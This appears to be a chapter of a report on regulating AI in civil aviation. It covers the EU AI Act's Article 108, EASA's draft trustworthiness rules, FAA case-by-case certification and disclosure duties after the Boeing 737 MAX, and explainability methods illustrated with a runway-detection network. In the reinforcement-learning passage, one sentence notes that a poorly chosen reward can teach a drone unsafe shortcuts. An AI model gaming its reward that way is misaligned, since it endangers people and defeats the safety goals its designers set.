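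The condition binds the Commission, not the aircraft maker, and "taken into account" gives the Commission wide discretion. The same Omnibus sets a stricter condition for machinery. According to the European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have amended only the Act and the Basic Regulation. The final text also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. To make sure that the move did not lower protection, the legislators required the Commission to adopt rules for machinery in which the Act's requirements "are reflected", and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. They must also reflect the Act's articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

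The aviation paragraphs refer only to Section 2 and set no date. The resulting gap may be small, since aviation already has its own systems for quality management and incident reporting. But if the Commission never adopted a rule on AI in aircraft, Article 108 alone would impose no requirements on applicants. The Omnibus also repeats that the Commission should respect the technical and regulatory features of civil aviation and not interfere with its existing authorities and approval procedures.

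### Which systems count as safety components

The condition applies only to AI systems that are safety components, and the Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience or better performance do not qualify, unless their failure would be dangerous.

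Landing guidance that a pilot follows through low cloud clearly qualifies. A network that recommends cruising altitudes to save fuel probably does not, if the worst result of bad advice is wasted fuel. Landing guidance used only on clear days is harder to classify, because its failure might count as minor in the safety assessment and the definition contains no threshold that corresponds to aviation's five severity classes. The authorities will need to settle such cases, perhaps by referring to the safety assessment that applicants must already do.

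Article 60a, also new, lets EU member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products before approval. To do so, a state must adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the provider must agree a test plan with the relevant authority. The tests are meant to check the system against Articles 8 to 15, so a manufacturer could gather evidence on those requirements before any aviation rule contains them. On the literal reading of Annex I, however, this option exists only for drones.

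### EASA's first proposal

EASA is drafting the aviation rules. Its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* divides the work into four subtasks: a general framework that responds to the Act, means of compliance and guidance to go with it, changes to the rules for the domains in Article 108, and changes to the rules for other domains. It gives aerodromes as an example of a domain outside Article 108, but the Omnibus has made that example out of date.

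The list of rules to amend has 17 entries. Besides aircraft design, it includes maintenance, drones, air taxis, pilot and controller licensing, ground handling and information security. Airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic control providers could therefore each face their own AI requirements, in addition to what aircraft manufacturers have to show.

The task's first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA published for comment on 10 November 2025. According to the Czech aviation authority's notice, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), the draft covers detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. The specifications would set out what an AI system has to achieve.

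EASA's draft covers AI that learns from data, at Level 1 (assistance) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes it as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI, with three months for comments. The draft's requirements are not specific to any one domain, so the same specifications could apply to a runway detector in a cockpit and a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft for controllers.

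EASA told Halldale that a system's authority and its effect on safety would together determine how much assurance it needs. The draft would initially limit how critical an AI system can be, as the 2024 concept paper does. It would also rule out learning during operation and allow updates only through a controlled, documented process.

EASA groups its wider framework under four themes, and the draft follows the same broad division.

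**Assurance** covers the evidence that a system performs its function safely within its declared operating conditions. An applicant would need a risk assessment covering both ordinary failures and hazards specific to AI, such as odd behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The applicant would also have to account for the system's training data.

**Transparency and explainability** covers the information that users, organisations and authorities need about a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs. Its audience is wider than that of Article 13 of the Act, which focuses on the deployer.

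**Human factors** covers the role people are supposed to play, including training, alerts, overriding the system and recovering after it fails. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. For example, a pilot who has two seconds to notice a drift in the landing guidance is nominally in the loop but can't do much about the drift.

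Some ethical concerns overlap with safety in the approval of avionics. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists concerns such as personal data, unfair bias, loss of skills and emotional attachment to the system. The slides also show EASA moving some ethical concerns to other areas. For example, over-reliance on AI goes to human factors, where specialists can assess it with the methods they already use for other automation.

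The same paper for Asia-Pacific regulators applies proportionality to AI tools that organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a formal demonstration that people can rely on it. If the organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. An engineer could therefore let an AI tool suggest test cases and then review each one personally, but would need much more evidence before letting the tool decide that the tests were sufficient.

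### How the proposal compares with the Act

The table matches the Act's requirements with the proposal as EASA and the training company CAE describe it in Halldale. Waller links the ethics objectives to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the Act. The other matches are based on subject matter.

| Article of the Act | What the Act requires | Corresponding part of EASA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | A risk assessment before authorisation, which the organisation revisits as it finds new hazards |
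| 10, data | Suitable, representative data and checks for harmful bias | Data that represent the operating conditions, with traceable sources, independent data sets and quality controls |
| 11, documentation | A technical file that lets authorities judge compliance | Proof of how the organisation trained and verified the model, and documented changes |
| 12, records | Automatic event logs | Traceable records for oversight and investigations |
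| 13, information for deployers | Output that deployers can interpret, and instructions for use | Explainability, so that operators understand the system's limitations |
| 14, human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system | Human-centred design, so that operators can intervene safely |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Suitable performance throughout the system's life | Verified performance and robustness, measurable indicators and monitoring in service |

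EASA's description probably matches the AI Act least closely on Article 12. The Act requires the system itself to be able to log events, whereas EASA describes records that organisations keep. A manufacturer could keep excellent records of training and updates even if its system stored no camera images in flight. The final rules need to treat the two duties separately and specify details such as what to record and for how long.

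Aviation rules go further than the Act in one respect, because an authority judges the evidence before the product enters service. Under the Act, many providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, but an aircraft maker with the same technical file has to justify it to EASA's specialists, who can ask for more evidence.

### Objections from pilots

The sharpest public criticism comes from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. It told Halldale, separately from the formal consultation, that humans must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings.

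This conflicts with the scope of the proposal, because Level 2 includes systems that act automatically under supervision. Article 14 of the Act allows this, since it requires effective oversight but not a human decision every time. If EASA accepted the pilots' position in full, it would have to remove much of Level 2 from the framework. The association may have a good case for some functions, especially where a pilot has too little time to notice and correct a mistake. But autopilots and other conventional automation already act without a pilot approving each action, so the association needs to explain why AI should be treated differently. Its best reason is that nobody can properly follow how some AI systems reach their results.

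It therefore calls for excluding "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. It also calls for AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Taken literally, these demands would exclude most large neural networks from critical functions. EASA accepts some opacity in less critical functions and compensates with data requirements, testing, monitoring and explanations. Whether this is enough depends on how good that evidence is.

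The association also wants manufacturers and operators to use data from pilots only with the pilots' collective consent, and it opposes using the data for commercial gain or to punish pilots. Logs that help investigators understand a bad landing could also help an airline discipline the crew, and pilots who expect that may resist the recording. The Act's logging requirement does not resolve this conflict, so aviation rules or agreements with pilots would have to.

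CAE's regulatory team was more positive. It described the draft's high-level requirements as a way to support the adoption of AI across aviation, including training, without defining the technology. But an applicant can't tell from such general requirements exactly what evidence a particular product needs.

### The second proposal and the next concept paper

A second proposal is supposed to connect the general framework to the rules for individual domains. It matters more to an aircraft maker than the first because it would link the AI specifications to the rules under which the company already seeks approval. Unmanned Airspace reported in its coverage of the first draft that the second would follow in 2026. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the first proposal among its recent work but does not mention publishing a second. The same week, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*,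 described the agency as still moving toward domain-specific requirements.

EASA is extending the concept papers on which it bases its rulemaking. Issue 2, published in March 2024, is the basis for RMT.0742. Proposed Issue 3, published on 3 June 2026, adds guidance for three areas that the first regulatory proposal leaves out.

The transparency duties change considerably at Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. An explanation on a cockpit display is useless if nobody is in the cockpit, and people have to oversee the system over a data link or through limits they set beforehand.

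In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, guided by a score. An engineer might reward a simulated drone for reaching its destination with plenty of battery left and penalise it for collisions. There are no labelled examples for an authority to inspect, so the applicant would have to disclose the simulator and the scoring rule. A badly chosen score can teach the model to take unsafe shortcuts, such as flying too close to buildings to save battery.

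Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit rules or a store of knowledge. For example, a maintenance system might conclude that a pump is failing because its pressure is low and its temperature is high. An engineer can read the rules that led to that conclusion and trace each one to a requirement. The hard part is showing that the rules are complete and don't conflict, which gets harder as their number grows.

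EASA describes Issue 3 as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The guidance may be well ahead of practice. According to Mitchell, EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a human can override, before 2035. It expects to approve fully autonomous ones only in 2050. The first issue of the industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 leaves out reinforcement learning, so an applicant using that technique would have EASA's guidance but no matching industry standard.

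### What is binding and what is proposed

Vendors' guides sometimes blur this distinction. iFactory's *EASA AI Trustworthiness Framework for Aviation*, for example, presents EASA's framework as "the regulatory baseline for every ML application that touches airworthiness", a quotation it attributes to EASA, although the framework is a draft. The page also gives 2026 as the start date for the Act's high-risk rules, but the Omnibus has since moved that date to 2 August 2028 for systems classed as high-risk under Annex I. Even after that date, the direct duties will not apply to aircraft.

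The position in September 2026 was as follows:

| Text | Status | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 108 and the Omnibus additions | In force; both have applied since 27 July 2026 | Bind the Commission when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components |
| Existing certification rules | In force | Bind applicants, whether or not a product contains AI |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance only |
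| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed; consultation opened in November 2025 for three months | None yet |
| Second proposal, for individual domains | In preparation | None yet |
| Concept Paper Issue 3 | Proposed; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | None yet |

An applicant who wants approval for the landing guidance therefore has no AI-specific regulation to comply with, but must still meet every ordinary safety requirement. EASA can ask for any evidence it needs to judge whether the system meets those requirements, including details of the training data and the model's limitations. Its concept papers give a good idea of what it is likely to ask for.

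## How authorities review AI projects case by case

Without AI-specific rules, the authority and the applicant have to agree, ideally early and in writing, on what evidence each project needs. A manufacturer planning the landing guidance would tell the FAA or EASA, before finishing the design, that a trained network finds the runway.

### Agreeing on the evidence

An applicant seeking FAA approval for a new aeroplane type normally submits a certification plan. The plan describes the design, proposes a schedule, lists the regulations that apply (the certification basis) and explains how the applicant intends to comply with each one. Mistakes at this stage are expensive. For example, a manufacturer developing a neural network that uses runway images might have to collect them again after the network is finished.

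If existing guidance doesn't settle a question, the FAA and the applicant work through it in an issue paper, which records both positions and the FAA's conclusion. For AI, the question is usually the means of compliance. An issue paper on the landing guidance system might specify which airports and weather conditions the test images must cover and how many errors are acceptable.

Special conditions go further because they add requirements. The FAA writes them for a particular design with a novel or unusual feature that the regulations don't adequately cover. Its list of known certification issues for large aeroplanes includes rechargeable lithium batteries and inflatable seat restraints among the features that need special conditions (FAA, 2026). The conditions for inflatable restraints cover how well the restraints protect people and whether they could inflate by accident. A later applicant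 with a similar design can ask for similar conditions.

Authorities can also set special conditions for automation that doesn't use AI. In October, the FAA proposed special conditions for an automated takeoff system on an Embraer jet. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the conditions cover the runway distance the aircraft needs if the speed at which it raises its nose varies.

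EASA's nearest equivalent to an issue paper is the certification review item. It records a subject that needs a decision, such as a special condition or a new means of compliance, and tracks the discussion until EASA closes it. EASA can also work with a company under an innovation partnership contract before the company applies for approval. EASA and Daedalean used such contracts to study how to assure neural networks, and their joint reports of 2020 and 2021 influenced EASA's later concept papers. These contracts do not approve a product, so the company still has to apply and supply the evidence.

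EASA recommends that other authorities hold early, non-binding technical exchanges with applicants. It suggests that applicants first describe the system's purpose, limits, data sources, validation evidence and human role, and how they will monitor it in service. The two sides would discuss detailed routes to approval only after that.

Case-by-case review lets the authority tailor the evidence it asks for to the product, which is useful while nobody knows what a good general rule would be. But it is slow, and two applicants with similar networks may face different demands without knowing it. A bill introduced in the U.S. House (2026) would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and turning recurring subjects into stable policy.

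### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA set out its general approach in the 2024 roadmap. An advisory committee had asked for work on AI assurance in 2022. Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, describes two rounds of discussion with industry before the release. Pham is the agency's chief scientific and technical adviser on AI. The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and it has seven principles:

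- **Work within the aviation ecosystem.** Existing requirements and methods apply unless the FAA finds them inadequate. If pilots misunderstand a system, the FAA treats that as an ordinary human-factors problem unless AI adds a new risk.
- **Focus on safety.** The FAA has no authority over AI's wider social effects. It would still act on bias in a pilot-health monitor that worked better for some ethnic groups than others, because that affects safety.
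- **Avoid personification.** AI can perform autopilot functions, but the FAA does not want anyone to call it a copilot.
- **Separate learned AI from learning AI.** The FAA gives lower priority to models that keep learning in service.
- **Take an incremental approach.** The FAA and companies gain experience on real projects before the FAA writes general guidance.
- **Use the safety continuum.** Companies start where society accepts more risk, such as experimental aircraft and small drones, and with functions whose failure would be minor.
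- **Use industry standards.** The FAA will adopt these where they suit aviation, and it supports the work on ARP6983/ED-324.

The rule against personification matters in practice because a pilot who thinks of the landing guidance as a colleague may expect it to make human mistakes, such as hesitating in bad weather, when it might instead give a steady and completely wrong answer. The FAA also worries that describing AI in human terms obscures who is responsible. If the network fails, its designer is accountable and can't blame the AI. Companies likewise remain responsible for any compliance document that an AI tool helped to write.

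The roadmap defends case-by-case review by arguing that AI techniques and uses vary too much for one guideline to define the evidence for all of them. The FAA would start with issue papers. Once the same questions had come up in several projects, it would publish its answers in certification position papers, and later in advisory circulars agreed with other authorities.

### The missing policy statement

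In its roadmap, the FAA promised a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI, whether in the product or in writing its supporting documents, and to begin discussing a route to approval early. A companion memo would list the points to cover in an issue paper. The FAA planned to have drafts of both at the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses of AI in the first quarter of 2026.

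The policy statement does not seem to have been published. In its issues list for large aeroplanes, dated 30 March 2026, the FAA tells applicants planning to use AI or machine learning to coordinate with its avionics software unit, and warns that they may need an issue paper on the means of compliance. The list does not refer to any AI policy, memo or position paper. Its entries on other subjects do cite such documents, including drafts, so the omission is probably not an oversight.

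The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) has much the same entry on AI. Under adaptive autopilots, which it describes as non-deterministic, it adds that the agency is still working on draft policy. An applicant looking in March for the promised instructions would have found two sentences in a long list of other issues. On 28 September, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts, though the FAA may have an internal draft, or may have opened and closed a consultation between March and September.

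The delay matters less for a company that already talks to the FAA regularly than for a new supplier that does not realise its image-processing software counts as AI, or for a manufacturer that has used a language model to draft its safety assessment. The lists include questions only about AI in the design, while the planned statement would have covered both cases.

### The Boeing 737 MAX precedent

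The best-known failure of disclosure in recent aviation involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX, which was conventional software rather than AI. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aeroplane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two airliners crashed, killing 346 people.

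The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but important parts of the agency did not know how much it had changed. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, where it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but later extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed was still working from the earlier description. The group removed MCAS from its report, and most pilots' manuals did not explain the system.

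In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. A House of Representatives investigation had also found that a Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds, and the company did not give the FAA the simulator result.

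An authority can therefore receive an accurate description and still approve the wrong system if the design changes and nobody updates the description. This is a serious risk with trained models, because a manufacturer can retrain the landing network and change its behaviour without editing the source code.

Boeing's engineers could explain exactly what MCAS would do with a given sensor reading, so full disclosure might well have exposed the danger. But the maker of a neural network may not know about a dangerous behaviour, and disclosure rules do little in that case.

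### What the 2020 act requires

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, a notice from March 2026, quotes its main disclosure provisions. The FAA must require companies that apply for or hold a type certificate for a large aeroplane to submit:

- the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical control function or changes the flight path or airspeed
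- the same information for autopilots and autothrottles, and how they tell the crew which mode they are in
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic outcome
- any poor handling quality that meets the regulations only with the help of software
- safety assessments for the automatic systems above, and for anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic

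MCAS would have fallen under several of these headings. The headings don't mention AI, so what the manufacturer must disclose about the landing guidance depends on what the guidance does. If the network steers the aeroplane, the first or second heading applies. If it only displays a deviation and its worst failure is minor, the act's list may not cover it, but the ordinary certification rules still apply.

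After the first submission, companies must still disclose new information, or a change to the design or analysis, that would "materially alter" what they submitted. The FAA interprets this broadly to include anything that could affect the evidence of compliance, an assumption about pilots or training, or the FAA's decision on how closely to be involved. A retrained network that performs worse over snow would surely count. Companies need not report speculative changes, but the FAA expects them to report a change once it is more likely than not to go ahead.

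The act also requires the FAA to reassess, at milestones during certification, whether a changed system has become novel or unusual. For the landing guidance, sensible milestones might include the choice of training data, the end of training and any later retraining, though the notice does not mention these.

The act's disclosure provisions leave out supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to existing aircraft. An avionics supplier could use one to add landing guidance to an older airliner and avoid the act's list. More than five years after the act passed, the FAA was still writing the regulation to implement the provisions. The March 2026 notice is the third interim policy and has no legal force of its own. The FAA argues that applicants already provide the information under existing rules, without labelling it "safety critical".

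A separate draft policy covers amended type certificates, the kind Boeing sought for the MAX. According to the US Department of Transportation (DOT), applicants would have to disclose every new system and planned change they know of in a single document at the start. This should make it harder for an important change to get lost among separate submissions. Even if the policy had applied to Boeing, it would not have revealed the later expansion of MCAS without the duty to report changes.

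### What the authority needs

An applicant's disclosures are of little use unless someone at the authority can judge them. EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific regulators suggests questions for early discussions. The table applies these questions to the landing guidance.

| Area | What the authority would ask |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Which decisions does the guidance influence, and what must pilots not use it for? |
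| Safety impact | What risk does the network introduce, and how does the test evidence support the safety assessment? |
| AI assurance | How did the applicant select, label and protect the images, and does the network perform well on new or degraded ones? |
| Human role | Can the pilot realistically notice and correct a mistake, in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones? |
| Monitoring | How will the operator or manufacturer notice falling performance, misuse or a cyberattack? |
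| Authority's capability | What expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence does the authority need, and what needs an independent assessor? |

Authorities could most easily neglect the last row, because it concerns them as well as the applicant. Documents show what the applicant reports having done. With audit access, an inspector could pick images at random, check the labels and ask why engineers had rejected others. With access to the network itself, the authority could run it on images that the applicant had never seen. Applicants would find that test much harder to prepare for, but the authority would need its own images and people who can interpret the results.

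Such people are scarce. According to the roadmap, the FAA cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience to oversee AI. By 2024 it had hired Pham and "several" certification specialists with AI experience, and it planned a network in which staff could help each other with AI projects. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* counts 7,477 aviation safety staff in January 2026, but their work ranges from inspecting airlines to investigating accidents. EASA advises authorities to set up a group with expertise in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors, since no single specialist could answer all the questions above.

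Authorities may also use AI to review the evidence. *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in November that the agency was exploring AI to help certify novel aircraft. The roadmap had suggested that a language model might one day read all the material on an aircraft, which no single person can do, and find gaps in it. It also warned that such models can invent material. If the applicant writes its safety assessment with one language model and the authority checks it with a similar one, both models might miss the same error, so people would still have to check the important conclusions.

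### Delegation to company staff

The FAA authorises outside people, called designees, and units of employees within some companies to examine some of the evidence. At the end of 2025, the FAA had 1,889 designees and 63 organisations with delegated authority in aircraft certification. It couldn't easily replace them, and company engineers often know a product better than anyone in government.

Delegation has an obvious weakness, because the company pays the people who check its work. The House investigation of the MAX found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known about the slow simulator response and had not reported it. The 2020 act tightened oversight of these employees. In the past fiscal year, the FAA published revised procedures with clearer ways to identify and deal with interference in their work. The act's disclosure duties also apply regardless of delegation, so a company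 must still tell the FAA even if it has told an employee in its own unit.

The FAA planned to involve itself directly in AI projects because the technology is novel. This seems right for now. A designee can reliably check that a company followed an established method, but there is none for most trained models, so the designee would have to decide what counts as enough evidence. EASA similarly chooses how closely to examine each part of a project according to how novel, complex and critical it is, and leaves more of the routine work to companies whose design organisations it has approved.

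### What the public can see

The public can read special conditions and usually comment on them before they become final. A June list of federal notices compiled by ARSA (2026), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, describes one design feature as an architecture that gives outside networks more access to an aeroplane's previously isolated electronics. Readers learn what worries the FAA, but not how well the manufacturer's protection performed in tests. The FAA also publishes its *Aircraft Certification Product Issues Lists*, but warns that they are not comprehensive. Safety assessments, test results and most issue papers stay confidential.

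AI projects could be even less visible to the public. In the roadmap, the FAA expected special conditions to record what it had learned from each project, for use in later ones. But it also expected existing regulations to be adequate for a frozen network, and the AI entries in both issues lists mention only issue papers on the means of compliance. If the FAA never needs a special condition for the landing guidance, it could approve the system without publishing the criteria it used.

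Manufacturers have good reasons for secrecy. Labelled images from thousands of landing approaches are expensive to collect, and a competitor who got them could skip much of that work. Publishing a network's weights could help an attacker design a runway marking that fools it. Applicants may also be more candid with an authority if they trust it to keep their test failures private.

The case for outside scrutiny is strongest where the authority has little expertise. Independent researchers may find faults that both the applicant and the authority missed, particularly if they made the same assumption about how pilots will react. After the two fatal MAX crashes, the passenger group FlyersRights sued for documents about Boeing's fixes so that independent experts could check the FAA's decision to let the aeroplane fly again. A federal appeals court ruled for the FAA in 2023 because Boeing had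 supplied the material in confidence, so outsiders could not examine the detailed evidence.

An aircraft manufacturer may buy the landing network from a supplier that refuses to reveal its training images. The manufacturer then has to vouch for evidence it has not seen. The supplier could show the data directly to the authority instead. This protects the supplier's secrets, but the manufacturer still needs to know the network's limits so it can design the rest of the system around them.

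Commercial secrecy can justify withholding weights and images from the public, but it is a poor reason to withhold them from the authority. It also hardly justifies hiding the acceptance criteria, approved operating conditions or measured error rates. An authority could publish these and let independent assessors examine the rest under a confidentiality agreement. Manufacturers might object that error rates are easy to misread, so the authority should publish each rate with the conditions in which it was measured.

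### When authorities differ

The UK left the EASA system at the end of 2020, and its Civil Aviation Authority now approves designs itself. The authority's 2024 AI strategy applies the government's general principles, including safety, transparency and accountability, through existing aviation law. China's authority issued special conditions for the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless passenger aircraft, in February 2022 and granted it a type certificate in October 2023. The approval shows that an authority can accept a very unusual aircraft without first writing a general rule, but it does not establish a method for assuring neural networks.

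A manufacturer that wants to sell abroad needs each country to accept its design. Under bilateral agreements, the authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies the design, and the importing authority validates that decision instead of repeating all the work. It concentrates on new features and on points where the rules differ. Even a small difference could cause a design approved in Europe to fail in the United States. When testing glass partitions in cabins, for example, EASA's method accepts some flying fragments after an impact, whereas the FAA allows none.

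Differences over AI may be harder to settle because the two authorities do not ask for quite the same things. EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers ethics, but the FAA's roadmap does so only where ethics affects safety. Pham says the FAA's goal is mutual acceptance of design approvals. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to harmonise approval routes for advanced technologies and introduce automated flight deck systems faster. The announcement did not include a common method for AI. Until there is one, a company selling in both markets would be wise to involve both authorities before it trains its model.

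An authority's willingness to recognise another's approval also depends on trust, which the Boeing 737 MAX damaged. The FAA cleared the aeroplane to return to service in November 2020. EASA did its own review, cleared it in January 2021, and added a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning. An importing authority that wanted to examine a neural network as closely would need the supplier to agree to share the same confidential data with it as with the first authority.

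## Explanations for engineers, certifiers and investigators

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA sets separate explainability objectives for two audiences, because an engineer can study the landing network for weeks while a pilot on approach has seconds. The objectives for pilots, controllers and other end users come under "operational explainability", and those for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators come under "development and post-ops explainability".

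EASA expects explanations for engineers and authorities at every AI level, and how much explanation it expects depends mainly on how critical the system is. For end users, it sees a need for new kinds of explanation only from Level 1B upwards, because working with a Level 1A system is much like working with existing equipment. If the landing guidance only displays a deviation, good display design may be enough for the pilot, but the manufacturer still has to explain the network to the authority.

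### The four objectives

The concept paper numbers its explainability objectives. The first four ask the applicant to plan the explanations and give each output a confidence level:

- EXP-01: list everyone other than end users who needs an explanation at any stage of the system's life, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise.
- EXP-02: describe what each of these people needs explained.
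- EXP-03: identify and document methods that meet those needs.
- EXP-04: design the system so that it can indicate how much confidence to place in an output, based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty.

For the landing guidance, the results of EXP-01 and EXP-02 might look like this:

| Reader | Question | Expertise the applicant might assume |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the network's supplier | Why does accuracy drop over snow? | Knows neural networks well |
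| Safety engineer at the aircraft manufacturer | When could the guidance drift without warning? | Knows the aeroplane, perhaps not machine learning |
| Certification specialist | Does the network depend on the runway itself? | Knows the rules, may need training in machine learning |
| Accident investigator | What in this camera image led to this output? | Has the recorded data, but may not know the design |

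EASA wants the explanations to serve at least three purposes. One is to strengthen the link between input and output. Engineers can't trace a weight to a requirement, but they may be able to show which parts of an image determine the network's estimate of the runway position. Another is to find residual bias, which is systematic error left in the trained model or in the version that runs on the aircraft. For example, if most training images show a road to the left of the runway, the network might consistently place the runway too far left. A third is to show that there are no unintended behaviours, which is much harder because an engineer can examine only some of what a large network does.

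EXP-03 doesn't set a pass mark. The methods must meet the needs the applicant listed under EXP-02, so vaguely described needs are easy to meet. An authority would be wise to review the list of needs before the applicant chooses any methods. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects to add objectives or means of compliance as research progresses.

An applicant may have to repeat the work when it reuses a model. If the supplier sells the landing network for another aircraft, EASA expects the list of readers and their needs to stay the same, but EXP-03 applies again. If the supplier only moves the approved model to a new processor, EXP-03 needs no change. EXP-04 applies in both cases, so the applicant must review the confidence level again even when the network's weights are identical.

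Both later drafts, NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 3, keep explainability. Proposed Issue 3 still separates the two audiences, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters. The essay calls the technical side simply "development explainability" and says it is for the same readers. In September 2026, EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

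### Explaining one output

Suppose the network places the near left corner of a runway eight pixels too far left. The camera image shows a grey runway with white markings, dark grass around it and a pale road alongside. An engineer wants to know why the network made the error. Methods that explain a single result like this work at what EASA calls the output level. The agency names three, taken from its 2021 study with Daedalean.

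A saliency map shows how sensitive a network's output is to each pixel. For a network that locates runway corners, the software calculates how far a predicted corner would move if one pixel became slightly brighter, repeats this for every pixel, and colours the image accordingly. If a road is bright on the map and the true runway edge is dark, the network has probably misidentified the road as the runway edge.

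Local approximation replaces the network with a simpler model that behaves similarly for this image. The engineer divides the image into perhaps 50 regions, greys out random selections of them, and runs the network on a few hundred altered copies. The software then fits a weighted sum that uses the visible regions to predict where the network will place the corner. A weight of minus seven pixels for the road would mean that showing the road moves the network's estimate seven pixels to the left.

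Activation visualisation shows where in the image an intermediate calculation responds strongly. It might show that the same part of the network responds to both the road and the runway edge. It doesn't show whether that response affected the final answer, so the engineer would need one of the other methods to find out.

### Explaining the model itself

Item-level methods describe the whole trained model instead of one result. The ones EASA names apply to convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across them. At each position, the software multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products.

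In filter visualisation, the engineer looks at these weights directly. For example, a filter might have three identical rows:

−1  0  1

The filter gives zero on uniform grass because the left and right columns cancel. Suppose the grass has a brightness of 60, the runway 180 and the road 200. Where the left column lies on grass and the right column on runway, each row gives 180 − 60 = 120, and the three rows add up to 360. At the left edge of the road, each row gives 140, and the total is 420. The filter responds more strongly to the road than to the runway, which could explain the misplaced corner.

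Looking at a filter's weights works well only for the first layer. Filters in later layers process the results of earlier filters, not pixels, so a person learns very little from looking at their weights.

For later layers, the engineer can look for maximally activating inputs, the images that produce the strongest response from one filter. Software finds them by running thousands of images through the network. If the results for a "runway edge" filter include as many roads as runways, the engineer has learned that the network doesn't distinguish them reliably, and that the problem goes beyond one image. Generative methods instead create such an image by adjusting its pixels until the response stops growing, which may produce a pattern that no camera would record.

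### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes. People can find an unfaithful explanation convincing, particularly when it matches what they would have done. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that explanations added after the fact can give a false sense of understanding. They call for tests of whether such explanations reflect real causes and remain stable.

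Engineers can test a saliency map by changing the image. If the map highlights the road, they cover the road with a grey rectangle and measure how far the network's predicted corner moves, then do the same with an equally large patch of grass. If the prediction moves seven pixels when the road is covered and almost none when the grass is, the map passes. The test is imperfect because the network may also react to the rectangle's edges.

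They can also change the network by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. This erases everything the network learned, so the map should change completely. If the map still neatly outlines the runway, it reflects the edges in the image and provides little information about the network.

The small network described earlier makes it possible to check a local approximation exactly. It should return an aeroplane's distance from the centreline, but its output starts to fall once the aeroplane is more than 5 metres to the right. Suppose an engineer wants to explain the output at 4 metres and tries five nearby inputs:

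| Input (metres right) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (metres) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The straight line that best fits these points rises by 0.2 metres for each metre of deviation. This describes the network badly, because the output rises by 1 metre per metre of deviation up to 5 metres, then falls by 3 metres per metre. The line accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the output, so an engineer who checks the fit will know not to trust it.

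If the engineer uses inputs between 3 and 5 metres instead, the line fits perfectly and shows the output rising one for one with the input. That explanation is completely faithful, but a network without the fault would get the same one. An item-level method does better because it can show that the third unit responds only when the aeroplane is more than 5 metres to the right. An engineer who noticed this would ask what the unit was for.

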